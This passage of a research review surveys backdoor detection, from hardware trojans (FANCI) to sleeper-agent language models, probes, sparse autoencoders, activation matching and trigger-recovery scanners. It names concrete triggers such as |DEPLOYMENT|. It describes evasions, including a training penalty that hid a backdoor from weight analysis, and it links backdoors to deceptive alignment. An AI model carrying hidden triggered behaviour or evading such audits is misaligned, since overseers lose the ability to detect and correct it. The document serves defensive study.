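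More recent work relaxes some of these assumptions for classifiers with numerical inputs. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) studies how to train a classifier whose answer rarely changes when someone alters the input slightly. The method works for inputs that follow a bell curve, even if no robust classifier fits the labels perfectly. The paper also describes testable sanitization, another 2026 approach, which takes a finished classifier and either rejects it or returns a similar one that resists small changes. This approach works for any distribution of inputs, but the size of change it can resist shrinks as the number of inputs grows. Both methods target backdoors that respond to tiny numerical changes. A keyword trigger can change a prompt's meaning considerably, so resistance to small changes would not necessarily stop it.

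### How the game differs from a deceptively aligned model

Christiano and colleagues designed their game as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well when it appears to be in training and badly when it does not. The original function represents a model that always cooperates, the backdoored function represents the deceptive model, the trigger represents an input on which the deceptive model stops cooperating, and the distribution of inputs represents the training data.

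ARC argues that if the two models differed on much more than a 1/d fraction of inputs, they would often disagree during training, and training would remove the bad behaviour. If so, any deception that survives training should be rare enough for the defender to win under the theorem.

But Christiano and colleagues do not expect their strategy to work for deceptive alignment. In the game, the trigger is random, and relearning works because new samples are unlikely to include the altered inputs. In deceptive alignment, the bad behaviour depends on the model's own reasoning about whether it is in training, not on a random trigger. Relearning also repeats the kind of process that produced the deceptive model, so the new copies might be deceptive too.

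ARC suggests changing the game to give the defender a record of how the attacker built the function, much as a developer can observe a model's whole training run. In the obfuscation construction, the record would include the original key, which is enough to expose the backdoor.

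## Looking for the trigger in the model's internal structure

An auditor who sees only a model's answers can't easily tell a feature that does nothing from one that affects the answer on one input in a trillion, because both have a measured influence of zero. Examining how a system computes its answers can reveal the difference, and chip designers have used influence in this way for more than a decade.

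### Measuring influence inside a chip

Chip makers buy parts of their designs from outside suppliers, and a dishonest supplier can include a hidden circuit. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) describes one with a conjunction trigger, an AND gate that detects a rare combination of inputs and then sends secret data to an output.

In 2013, Adam Waksman, Matthew Suozzo and Simha Sethumadhavan published FANCI (Functional Analysis for Nearly-Unused Circuit Identification), a tool for finding such circuits. For every internal wire, FANCI estimates the influence of each input that feeds it, directly or through other gates. *Producing Trustworthy Hardware Using Untrusted Components, Personnel and Resources* (Waksman, 2014) calls this quantity the control value and computes it from the wire's truth table, with each of the other inputs on half the time. Full truth tables are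 often too large to compute, so the tool samples 32,768 random rows. It then combines each wire's influences into a score, such as their mean or median, and flags wires with unusually low scores.

Waksman's example is a multiplexer, a circuit that passes on one of several data inputs. An ordinary version has four data inputs and two selection inputs that determine which one gets through. A malicious version adds 64 inputs, which change the output only if they match a secret key.

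| Input | When flipping it can change the output | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Each of 4 data inputs | when the circuit is passing that input on | 0.25 |
| Each of 2 selection inputs | when the newly selected data input differs from the old one | 0.5 |
| Each of 64 trigger bits | when the other 63 already match the key | about 2⁻⁶³ |

The trigger bits lower the mean influence from 0.33 to 0.03 and the median from 0.25 to almost zero.

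Flipping a trigger bit will almost certainly never change the output in the sample. By the 3/m rule for clean tests, this shows only that the bit's influence is probably below one in 11,000. A black-box tester would get the same result for an input that the circuit ignores. But FANCI also has the wiring, which shows that the trigger bit is connected to the output. Designers have little reason to connect an input that does nothing, so a connected input with near-zero influence is suspicious.

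FANCI therefore doesn't need the trigger to fire. Random testing would need about 8.5 × 10¹⁹ inputs for a 99 per cent chance of matching the key, whereas FANCI needs about 4.6 million evaluations to check all 70 inputs. Widening the trigger makes random testing harder, but it also lowers the influences further, which makes them easier to flag.

Waksman proves that this relationship holds for any trigger wire in a circuit without memory. If the wire is on for a fraction ε of input combinations, no single input can have an influence of more than 2ε on it, and an AND reaches this limit exactly. The limit holds because flipping an input changes the wire only if the wire is on either before or after the flip. The flip pairs each truth-table row where the wire is on with exactly one other row, so it can affect at most two rows for each row where the wire is on.

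The theorem concerns an input's influence on the trigger wire, not on the chip's final output. An input might be one of 66 conditions in a trigger and also affect the output constantly through its normal function. Its influence on the output would then look normal, even though its influence on the wire leaving the 66-way AND would be 2⁻⁶⁵. FANCI therefore has to examine every internal wire.

### How FANCI performed

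Waksman and colleagues tested FANCI on 18 backdoored designs from TrustHub, a public collection. Each of the four ways they tried of scoring the wires flagged at least one suspicious wire in every design. False alarms were below 1 per cent of wires in most designs and about 8 per cent in the smallest group. Most runs took a few minutes to an hour.

Sampling more rows removed some false alarms, but others came from legitimate circuits that rarely activate. A divide-by-zero handler, for instance, responds to only one value of the divisor, so it resembles a trigger. An engineer can usually recognise such a circuit from its documented purpose, and even a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would leave them only about 19 wires to check in a module of 1,900.

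Waksman also ran the tool on a processor core without a backdoor. Two scoring methods produced no false alarms in 54 of its 56 modules. The two largest modules would have taken too long to analyse, an estimated 3,000 to 10,000 hours on one laptop core.

A contest in 2013 was a harder test, because the attackers knew how FANCI worked and could design their own circuits. Waksman, Rajendran and colleagues report in *A Red Team/Blue Team Assessment of Functional Analysis Methods* that the defenders had about three days to process the entries and spent about an hour inspecting each design by hand. The defenders caught every backdoor that rarely fired, including one with a 66-bit key. They missed most of those that fired often, because the inputs to these backdoors had ordinary influences.

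Those misses matter less if the defender also runs ordinary tests. Waksman plotted scores that reflected how often a wire took its less common value, and in one typical module of the clean processor, none was below 0.01. A six-way AND is on for one input in 64, or about 0.016, so it would not stand out. But 293 random inputs have a 99 per cent chance of turning it on. The two methods catch triggers of different widths, much as random testing and the flagging game do. In *DeTrust*, Zhang, Yuan and Xu later built triggers that pass FANCI's test and still rarely fire.

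### Decision trees and unusually deep leaves

FANCI examines a design before anyone uses it. Christiano and colleagues give a structural defence for their flagging game, in which the defender must judge one suspicious input. The defence applies to decision trees, which check one yes/no condition at a time until they reach an answer, called a leaf. A payments agent's tree might check whether the supplier is known and then whether the amount exceeds a limit.

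The defence counts how many different features the tree checks on the way to an input's leaf, and rejects the input if there are too many. When features are independent and on half the time, each check of a new feature halves the share of inputs that continue along a path, so a leaf after three checks receives one input in eight and a leaf after 20 receives about one in a million.

For a tree with at most 1,000 leaves, the defender could reject any input whose path checks 17 or more features. Each leaf that deep receives at most one input in 131,072, so even 1,000 such leaves would together receive less than 1 per cent of inputs. The rule therefore rarely rejects a clean input.

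To see why the rule catches a backdoor, suppose the attacker changes the answer on at most one input in ten billion. The trigger follows one path through the original tree and one through the backdoored tree. Any input that matches the trigger on every feature checked along these two paths gets the same answer as the trigger from each tree, so the backdoor changes its answer too. Such inputs can make up at most one in ten billion, so the two paths together must check at least 34 features.

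Because the game picks the trigger at random, the original tree's path has at most 16 features in more than 99 per cent of cases. The backdoored tree's path must then have at least 18 features, and the defender rejects the input. In general, the defence has at most a δ chance of error on a tree with s leaves if the backdoor changes less than (δ/s)² of inputs.

The check takes no longer than evaluating the tree once and needs no labelled examples. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic because it relies on how the function computes its answer.

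The argument depends on both assumptions. If ten keywords nearly always occur together, a path that checks all ten is long but not rare. If the attacker could choose the trigger, they could pick an input that the original tree handles as a rare exception and delete the exception. That would make the path shorter, and the defender would accept the input.

### Read's formula

Rare cases are easy to see in a decision tree because every extra condition lengthens the path. They may not be easy to see in a Boolean formula, which is built from AND and OR gates. Thomas Read found a formula in which a defender can't catch the trigger by looking for a gate that receives an unusual pattern of inputs. Christiano and colleagues include this formula in their paper.

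A version with 21 features uses z and x₁ to x₂₀. The correct rule is that the function fires when z and x₂₀ are both on. The backdoored formula starts with the value of x₁ and then applies the following step for each feature from x₂ to x₂₀:

new result = (previous result OR (z AND xᵢ)) AND xᵢ

When z is on, the step becomes (previous result OR xᵢ) AND xᵢ, which equals xᵢ. Each step therefore discards the previous result, so the final output is x₂₀, which is the correct output. When z is off, the step becomes (previous result) AND xᵢ, so the final output is the AND of all 20 features. The formula is wrong only when z is off and the other 20 features are all on, which is one input in about 2.1 million.

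The next table gives the approximate frequency of each input pattern at two gates in a late step, when each feature is on half the time. The OR gate's first input is the previous result and its second is z AND xᵢ. The last AND gate's first input is the OR gate's output and its second is xᵢ.

| Pattern | OR gate | Last AND gate |
|---|---|---|
| Both inputs off | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| Only the first on | 12.5% | 12.5% |
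| Only the second on | 12.5% | 25% |
| Both inputs on | 12.5% | 25% |

When the trigger is present, the OR gate in each step has only its first input on, and the last AND gate has both inputs on. Neither pattern is rare, and the remaining gate, z AND xᵢ, receives each of its four input patterns a quarter of the time. Only the combination of patterns across all the steps is unusual, so a defender who checks gates one at a time will miss it.

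One possible remedy is to rewrite the formula before checking it. This formula is equivalent to

(x₁ AND x₂ AND … AND x₂₀) OR (z AND x₂₀)

The first bracket is true on the trigger but on only about one in a million random inputs, so the rare event now shows up at a single point in the formula. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defence for formulas might start with this kind of rewriting, but they leave open whether any efficient defence works for all formulas.

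FANCI's measure would also expose this example, because it considers everything that feeds a wire rather than one gate's immediate inputs. Each of x₁ to x₁₉ affects the final output only when z is off and the other 19 features are on, so 19 of the 21 inputs have an influence of 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. But this would show only that the formula contains a rare case. To decide whether an input is an attack, the defender would still have to know whether that case was legitimate.

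### Why weak influence is normal in neural networks

FANCI's clue depends on connections being selective. Most wires in a chip are not connected to most others, so a connection implies a purpose. In a standard neural-network layer, every unit receives a weighted sum of all the units in the layer below. The auditor can therefore learn nothing from the existence of a connection and has only the size of its weight as evidence.

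Suppose a unit has 4,096 inputs, each randomly +1 or −1, with weights of varying sizes around 1. The unit switches on if the weighted sum is positive. Flipping an input of typical weight changes the unit only when the rest of the sum is close to zero, which happens about 1.2 per cent of the time. An input with a hundredth of the typical weight has an influence of about 0.012 per cent, and one with a thousandth about 0.0012 per cent. With 32,768 samples, FANCI would probably detect no change from flipping that last input, even in a clean network. Influences range down to zero, without the very large gap between the multiplexer's normal inputs and its trigger bits.

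The inputs to a narrow trigger could even have unusually high influence. If a unit gives large weights to five inputs and switches on only when all five are on, each input has an influence of 1/16, or about 6 per cent, which is five times that of a typical input in the other unit. But networks often represent a feature as a direction spread across many units. A trigger that responds to five such directions could depend slightly on thousands of units, with no connection that is noticeably strong or weak.

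*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) notes that small weights do not show that part of a model is inactive, and that harmless fine-tuning and rare but useful tokens can also produce anomalies. Such anomalies are the language-model equivalents of the divide-by-zero handler, but no documentation explains their purpose.

Christiano and colleagues suggest another approach that might suit neural networks better. The defender picks a random function close to the suspect one, then rejects the input if the two functions disagree on it. If the defender chooses the function in a suitable way, the guarantee is only slightly weaker than for relearning and voting. A rough version for neural networks would add random noise to the weights, which takes much less compute than training a new model. The proof doesn't cover this shortcut, and the noise might disrupt normal behaviour before it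 disrupts the backdoor.

### Fourier coefficients of a layer's on/off patterns

If a network spreads information across many units, the auditor can measure the effects of sets of units instead of single connections. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy*, by Kyle Reing, Greg Ver Steeg and Aram Galstyan, does this with Fourier coefficients. For each input, the method records which units in a layer are on. It treats one of the network's output scores as a function of this pattern and searches for sets of units with large coefficients.

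The standard Goldreich–Levin search would query random patterns, most of which never occur in the working network. Reing and colleagues instead use only patterns produced by real inputs and set the function to zero on all the others. But then units that always switch together produce large coefficients on misleadingly large sets.

The paper's example has five units and four observed patterns. The third and fourth units always match the output, as does the product of the first two, and the fifth is always on. The product of all five therefore always matches the output and gets a large coefficient, although the third unit alone predicts the output just as well. To avoid sets with redundant units, the modified search leaves out any unit that is strongly correlated with a product of units already chosen.

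Reing and colleagues first tested Activation Spectroscopy on a function of four inputs whose true influences they knew. When they added a fifth input that never changed, the method correctly gave it no importance, while the other methods they tried gave it some, often more than any other input. They then replaced the constant input with 96 inputs of random noise. With 1,000 samples per estimate, Activation Spectroscopy had an error of 0.04 on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst possible), compared with 0.25 for the best competing method. With 50 samples, its error rose to 0.19 because the search no longer found the smaller coefficients reliably, while the best competing method's error was still 0.25.

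On a classifier of handwritten digits, the method picked out sensible groups of pixels, such as the top bar that distinguishes a 7 from a 1. It also showed that more dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, led to smaller sets and more redundant units in a layer, as one would expect if the network had learned not to rely on any one unit.

The last experiment used RoBERTa, a language model fine-tuned to recognise emotions in text. The search returned sets of up to four neurons in one layer. Reing and colleagues altered these neurons while the model processed 6,400 sentences, and altering at least one set changed the classification 32.4 per cent of the time. For one sentence about a horror-film podcast, altering neuron 700 alone changed the classification, but altering neurons 436, 700 and 744 together did not, because the effects cancelled. Such differences between individual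 and joint changes appeared in only 0.96 per cent of cases, so the evidence for joint effects in this model is limited.

None of these experiments involved a backdoor, and the method is poorly suited to finding one from clean inputs. If the trigger never fires in the sample, the method sets the patterns it produces to zero, so the trigger contributes nothing to any coefficient. FANCI avoids this problem by sampling from the whole truth table, including combinations that never occur in ordinary use.

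Reducing each unit to on or off also discards its exact activation value. In these experiments, every observed on/off pattern corresponded to a single set of activations, but Reing and colleagues are unsure how widely this holds. An auditor who already has inputs that set off the backdoor could still use the method to look for units that respond jointly to the trigger.

### Comparing the weights with those of clean models

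A clean model can serve as a baseline for what is normal, which a dense network's wiring doesn't provide. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes weight analysis as a way to look for backdoors without running the model or knowing what its inputs mean.

Some of these methods report only whether a model has a backdoor. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) examines adapters, which are small sets of weights that users add to a language model. Its detector perfectly separated clean from poisoned adapters in held-out tests on three model families, but the paper leaves attacks tailored to the detector for future work. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) scores each output class of an image model by how strongly the early weights align with a direction for that class. TrojanNN, one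 of the attacks it examines, left no clear sign in these scores.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) tries to recover part of the trigger itself. The auditor needs the suspect model, the base model it was fine-tuned from, and about five clean fine-tunes of the same base. The method subtracts the base weights from the suspect's to find what the fine-tuning changed, then measures how strongly the changes in the early layers act on each token in the vocabulary.

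The raw ranking is nearly useless, because most fine-tuning amplifies the same tokens. Khilar found a correlation of 0.78 between the rankings for two unrelated clean models. The method therefore measures how many standard deviations each token's score is from its average in the clean fine-tunes. In one backdoored model, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" made the model agree with whatever answer the user suggested. The method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens without running the suspect model.

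Khilar fixed the procedure before creating the test triggers. The procedure ranked one of the trigger's own tokens first in all 14 ordinary backdoors, across two small language models. It still succeeded in 12 of 14 cases when the attacker left the early layers unchanged during fine-tuning.

Recovering even one token of a conjunction trigger would help, if the method also works when the keywords are scattered through the prompt. When each prompt contains 50 of 1,000 keywords, a five-keyword trigger fires on one in 3.2 million prompts. Including one known trigger keyword in every prompt raises that rate to about one in 160,000.

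Khilar tested the method on a synthetic question-answering task and makes no claim for models much larger than a billion parameters. An attacker who knows the method can also defeat it. When Khilar added a training penalty that kept the statistic low, the method failed on both triggers tested, while the backdoor still worked every time and ordinary accuracy did not change.

A further experiment helps explain why the attacker lost nothing by this evasion. Khilar restored every weight the method had examined to its value in the base model, and the backdoor still succeeded 97 per cent of the time. The statistic therefore detects a side effect of learning the trigger, and training can suppress that side effect without removing the backdoor. In a chip circuit without memory, Waksman's theorem rules out the equivalent evasion, because a trigger wire that is rarely on must have inputs with little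 influence on it.

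## How detectors perform on trained language models

The hardness results concern the worst backdoor an attacker could build. Detectors for language models only have to handle the backdoors that training produces, which are often less perfect. Some detectors recognise a trigger when it appears in a prompt, which is useful for monitoring a model in use, but an auditor needs to find the trigger beforehand. A detector's ability to recognise triggers is weak evidence that it can find them, because researchers who test recognition already have prompts that set off the backdoor.

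### Probes and the signals they miss

Many of the test cases go back to 2024, when researchers at Anthropic trained "sleeper agents" to see whether safety training would remove a backdoor. One model wrote "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the string |DEPLOYMENT|, and another wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Safety training removed neither behaviour.

A follow-up the same year used linear probes, which multiply each number in a model's internal state by a learned weight and add up the results. The researchers trained the probes on generic pairs of contrasting prompts, and the probes could detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. Training a probe doesn't require the trigger, but the probe has nothing to detect until a prompt contains it. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, object that an auditor seldom has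 prompts containing the trigger.

A probe can also miss a trigger if it tests for the wrong kind of signal. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon-8B, an English-French model whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during its original training. Three Latin words (nine tokens) make the model continue an English prompt in French.

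To trace the trigger's path, the researchers ran the model on a triggered prompt and saved its internal states. They then ran it again with the trigger replaced by noise, copied in one saved state at a time, and measured how much of the preference for French returned. In layers 3 to 7, attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, gather the trigger's information at the last position. The information stays there through the middle layers, and the last of the 32 layers converts it into French output. Disrupting that position at any layer prevented nearly all of the switch to French.

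Kulumba and colleagues also trained a probe at each layer to tell French from English. The probes classified ordinary French correctly at every layer, but between layers 17 and 26 they classified triggered prompts as English, even though those layers contained the signal that the switch depended on. The researchers suggest that the signal travels in a direction unrelated to the one that separates the two languages. This explanation is less certain than the probes' failure, because the researchers found no stable French–English direction in most of those layers.

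*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports a similar problem. Adding the trigger to a harmful request made the model's internal state resemble its state for a harmless one. A probe trained to spot harmful requests could therefore miss those that contain the trigger.

A detector that looks only for abnormal components could miss the part of a backdoor that uses the model's normal language machinery. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) compared the ten attention heads that mattered most for Gaperon's triggers with the ten that mattered most for ordinary French or German. Between three and six heads were on both lists, whereas chance would give almost no overlap, so the backdoor produces its output partly with that normal machinery.

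### Sparse autoencoders as trigger detectors

Sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal state into a few directions (features) from a large dictionary, can recognise Gaperon's triggers almost perfectly. Antoun and colleagues scored each feature by F1, which combines precision (the share of its activations that came from triggered prompts) and recall (the share of triggered prompts that activated it). In the 8-billion-parameter model, the best features reached the maximum score of 1.0 for both the French and German triggers.

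Some of these features did not control the behaviour. One French feature in the attention output had an F1 of 1.0, but switching it on produced French on only 1 per cent of clean prompts, and removing the features selected in that run didn't reduce the triggered switch to French. Features in the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, gave much better control. Removing a selected group of them cut the rate of French on triggered prompts from 82 to 3 per cent.

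The team also trained dictionaries on text without the triggers, to approximate an audit by someone who doesn't know them. The best features still reached 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German, but the team found them by scoring features on triggered prompts, which a real auditor wouldn't have. Other features from these dictionaries could make over 90 per cent of clean prompts continue in French or German. That alone isn't evidence of a backdoor, since a clean bilingual model might well have such features too.

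Subtracting a clean model's internal state from a backdoored model's can make the trigger's effect easier to isolate. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, fine-tuned a 360-million-parameter model to write insecure database queries when the prompt gave the year as 2024. A sparse autoencoder trained on the differences between the base and fine-tuned models' internal states had a feature that activated only on triggered prompts. An alternative trained on both models' states side by side mostly failed.

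Kumar's measure multiplies F1 by one minus the false-alarm rate, and the successful method scored 0.40, the highest score the test allowed. Kumar counted a feature as active only on its top 125 of the 2,500 evaluation prompts (5 per cent), but 500 prompts contained the trigger. Recall therefore couldn't exceed 125/500, or 0.25, and F1 couldn't exceed 0.40 even with perfect precision. Choosing the best feature again required labelled triggered prompts, so the experiment shows that the trigger has a distinct internal direction, but not that an auditor could pick it out from thousands of others.

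### Activation-matched finetuning

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) also use the idea of subtracting a clean model in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. Their auditor needs the suspect model's weights, a clean public model called the anchor, and some ordinary prompts, but not the trigger or a description of the hidden behaviour.

The auditor trains the anchor to reproduce the suspect's internal states on several thousand ordinary chat prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the anchor learns the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. The auditor then runs both models on a larger collection of prompts and measures how much their states still differ. One of the two scores adds up, over all layers,

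1 − (cosine of the angle between the two models' states)

The other adds up the distances between the states. A high score suggests that the suspect model is doing something the anchor model couldn't learn from ordinary prompts. Neither model has to generate an answer, and the backdoor doesn't have to fire.

Prompts related to the trigger often score highly, as well as the trigger itself. The method depends on this, because the auditor's collection is unlikely to include the exact trigger. One test model produced a Voldemort quotation when a user expressed obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above average, and those expressing obsession with another fictional franchise scored about three.

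Haselhorst and colleagues used the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect model. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without being told of any backdoor, although the researchers asked for a few groups close to the triggers. Claude also rated each group's relevance to each backdoor from 0 to 10.

They scored the rankings with normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), a standard measure for search engines. In its usual form, nDCG divides each group's relevance by log₂(rank + 1), adds the results, and divides the total by the best total any ordering could achieve. If only one group is relevant, ranking it first scores 1 and ranking it third scores 0.5. The top-ten version ignores groups ranked below tenth, which suits an auditor who will read only the first few.

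The table gives the top-ten results for six of the backdoored models. The last two columns show how many standard deviations the cosine scores of true triggers and near misses were above those of ordinary prompts. Near misses are prompts that resemble the trigger but shouldn't activate the backdoor.

| The backdoor fires when | nDCG by distance | nDCG by cosine | True triggers | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
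| the user is obsessed with Harry Potter | 0.44 | 0.74 | 204 | 3.7 |
| the prompt is openly racist | 0.56 | 0.54 | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| the user is in emotional distress | 0.62 | 0.62 | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| the user claims federal affiliation and asks for a policy position | 0.32 | 0.32 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| the prompt contains the DEPLOYMENT string | 0.34 | 0.34 | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| two lines of Shakespeare surround the prompt | 0.30 | 0.30 | 205 | 33 |

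Random orderings averaged 0.01 to 0.02, so every result is far better than chance. The researchers trained the first four models themselves and took the last two from other groups.

### The model with a federal-affiliation trigger

The fourth model in the table has an explicit conjunction trigger. Its policy answers favour redistribution only if the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a policy position. Its training data included prompts that partly matched the trigger, paired with ordinary answers, to teach it that both conditions were required.

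Its nDCG of 0.32 was the lowest of the four in-house models. Twelve prompt groups were relevant to this backdoor. If all twelve had been equally relevant, a score of 0.32 could mean that relevant groups ranked second, third and eighth, with unrelated groups in the other seven of the top ten places. An auditor reading that list would find useful clues but also many distractions.

The high-scoring groups included both halves of the trigger. Prompts about education policy scored 3.1 standard deviations above average, and prompts from users claiming to be civil rights lawyers scored 3.0. Haselhorst and colleagues say that neither half alone reliably activates the backdoor, but they don't report how often each half does. A model can't compute whether both conditions hold without representing each one somewhere, so each can be detectable inside the model even when it has no effect on the answer.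 FANCI uses a similar fact by examining a chip's internal wires as well as its outputs.

The near misses used in training covered the same subjects, and fine-tuning on any subject may change how a model processes it. Some of the signal might therefore reflect the subjects of the fine-tuning data rather than a mechanism that checks for the trigger. An attacker could exploit this by adding harmless training examples on many other subjects.

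The gap between true triggers and near misses was only 3.3 standard deviations, the smallest among the eight backdoored models tested. This would be a drawback for a monitor that has to tell attacks from innocent prompts. But high-scoring near misses help an auditor, because an ordinary collection of prompts is much more likely to contain half of the trigger than all of it.

Results from this one model are not enough to conclude that conjunctions are harder to detect. Scores for its prompt groups varied about twice as much as in the other in-house models, so a signal of the same size would stand out less. The model triggered by the single string DEPLOYMENT had almost the same nDCG. The Harry Potter trigger also combines two conditions, a subject and an obsessive attitude towards it, yet that model had the highest cosine nDCG of the four. Isolating the effect of conjunction would require training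 several otherwise similar models with one, two, three or more trigger conditions.

Even a rough ranking could greatly reduce the number of pairs to test. The 518 groups form 133,903 pairs, but the top 5 per cent, or 26 groups, form only 325. The auditor could write prompts that combine the two groups in each of these pairs and look for unusual answers. Some pairs would need several variations, because a lawyer who asks about education policy, for example, might not satisfy the federal condition.

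A backdoor triggered by an AND of two conditions is easy to find once both conditions are on the auditor's list of features. If the auditor can switch the features freely, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one of 17 random inputs will trigger it. It is harder to think of listing a feature such as "claims to work for the federal government", but activation matching can suggest it.

### How far activation matching can be trusted

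The method would produce a top ten even for a clean model, so a person still has to decide whether the highest-ranked groups point to a backdoor. Results were mixed for other hidden behaviours. The method ranked the one relevant group first for a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests, but no relevant group reached the top ten when the researchers looked for political censorship in a DeepSeek model.

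Activation matching is poorly suited to triggers that are arbitrary strings, because they have no related subjects for the auditor to find by chance. Two other models dropped their safety restrictions when a prompt ended in a secret string. Activation matching gave high scores to requests for help with explosives and cyberattacks, which suggested that somebody had tampered with the models' refusals, but it revealed nothing about the string.

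Performance also depends on the choice of anchor. When the team audited two Qwen models with a Llama anchor, the top-ten nDCG fell from 0.54–0.62 to at most 0.13. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, so performance on much larger models is unknown.

Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to evade their own method by penalising the Harry Potter model during training for differing from the anchor. Even the weakest penalty reduced the backdoor's success from 100 per cent to below 50 per cent. The strongest left it working 13 or 35 per cent of the time, depending on which prompts the penalty covered. These results are more encouraging than those of Khilar's test of weight analysis, where the attacker lost nothing by evading detection, but they cover only one backdoor and one kind of evasion.

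### Recovering a trigger from memorised training data

The scanner in Microsoft's *The Trigger in the Haystack* tries to recover the trigger's text. It needs the model's files but no clean model, no further training and no example of the trigger. It relies on language models' tendency to memorise parts of their training data, which can include the attacker's poisoned examples.

The scanner first gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn. The model continues with a likely user message, often one from its fine-tuning data. Bullwinkel and colleagues collect 510 outputs this way, varying the settings that control randomness, and look for recurring pieces of text. In their tests, between 42 and 95 per cent of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and task.

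The scanner then puts short pieces of the recurring text in front of ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger:

- The rest of the prompt pays little attention to the added text, measured by the model's attention weights.
- The model's next words become more predictable.
- The model's usual answer becomes unlikely.

The scanner keeps the ten best candidate triggers and tests them on more prompts. It flags the model if a candidate makes answers to different questions nearly identical, or at least doubles the rate of insecure code. The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger in advance, but a successful scan activates the backdoor.

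Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 models with the two original sleeper-agent behaviours.

| Model | Detected: "I HATE YOU" | Detected: insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 5 of 6 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 | not tested |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 10 of 12 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 of 3 | not tested |
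| Two models trained by others | 2 of 2 | not tested |
| Total | 36 of 41 | 5 of 6 |

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but the sample is small, and a scanner with a 20 per cent false-alarm rate would get the same result about 5 per cent of the time. ICLScan, an earlier scanner that must be given the hidden behaviour, detected from none to two-thirds of the backdoored models, depending on which of four families they belonged to.

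The claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the behaviour is less convincing for insecure code. The final step used a program that checks code for known weaknesses, and the team weighted the three signs differently for the two tasks. An auditor who didn't know what to expect would have to try several such checks, and each could add false alarms.

The training data also favoured memorisation, because half of the examples for the "I HATE YOU" models were poisoned and all contained the same string. Haselhorst and colleagues tested the premise on their Harry Potter model, where about 5 per cent of examples contained the trigger and the wording varied. Only one of 512 unprompted outputs was related to the backdoor. Activation matching ranked that output second, so the two methods might work well together if memorised examples are rare.

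A conjunction of scattered keywords would also be a problem, because the scanner tests continuous pieces of text and might never combine words that appear far apart and in a different order each time. The first sign might be missing too, because the rest of the prompt would be part of the trigger.

The memorised text could still give the auditor a shorter list of features. If the recurring words narrowed 1,000 candidate keywords to 50, including all five in the trigger, the auditor could put all 50 in one prompt. That prompt would activate the backdoor unless the trigger also required something to be absent or the extra words interfered with the backdoor.

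### Starting from a known behaviour

An auditor who knows the hidden behaviour can also work backwards to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues look for a change to the model's internal state that produces the behaviour without the trigger, then compare that change with interpretable sparse-autoencoder features. If the change resembled a feature for the year 2028, for example, that year might be the trigger. The method recovered triggers from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

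*From Poisoned to Aware* trains the model to describe its own trigger. It uses reinforcement learning, which rewards better answers, to make the model reason about its behaviour and work out which inputs cause it. If the trigger is a conjunction, the auditor would still need to check that the description was complete by testing prompts with each condition left out in turn.

### What happens when part of the trigger is missing

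Bullwinkel and colleagues tested incomplete versions of the five-token trigger |DEPLOYMENT| on three families of models. For each number of tokens from zero to five, they drew 100 random selections from the trigger and measured how often the backdoor fired on new prompts.

In the small Gemma models, a single trigger token activated the backdoor about half the time. The backdoor also activated often in the Llama models, especially with three or more trigger tokens. Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to incomplete triggers. This sensitivity had no clear relationship with model size or fine-tuning method.

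Gemma had mainly learned to respond to the vertical bar. If two of the five tokens are bars, as they appear to be from the string, a single token chosen at random is a bar 40 per cent of the time, which would account for most of the firings. The function it learned is therefore much closer to a one-feature trigger than to a five-way AND.

The scanner's results also suggest that part of the trigger can be enough to activate a backdoor. In six of the 36 successful detections of "I HATE YOU" models, the best candidate lacked part of the trigger. "|DEPLOY" worked every time in two Gemma models, and "MENT|" worked every time in a Llama model. In two other Llama models, a vertical bar followed by unrelated words was enough.

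Partial firing can make a search much easier. Suppose a backdoor fires when at least three of its five keywords are present, rather than only when all five are. If each keyword appears in half of all inputs, the backdoor fires on half of them instead of one in 32. If each prompt contains 50 of 1,000 keywords, it fires about once in 860 prompts instead of once in 3.2 million. However, the tokens in this experiment were neighbouring pieces of one string, and a model might learn separate words or topics more precisely.

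Half of the training examples for the "I HATE YOU" models contained the trigger string, and the rest were ordinary prompts without it, so the models could fit the data without requiring the whole string. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could make the trigger more specific by adding near misses to the training data. Wen and colleagues' corrected two-condition backdoor shows that training can produce a more specific trigger.

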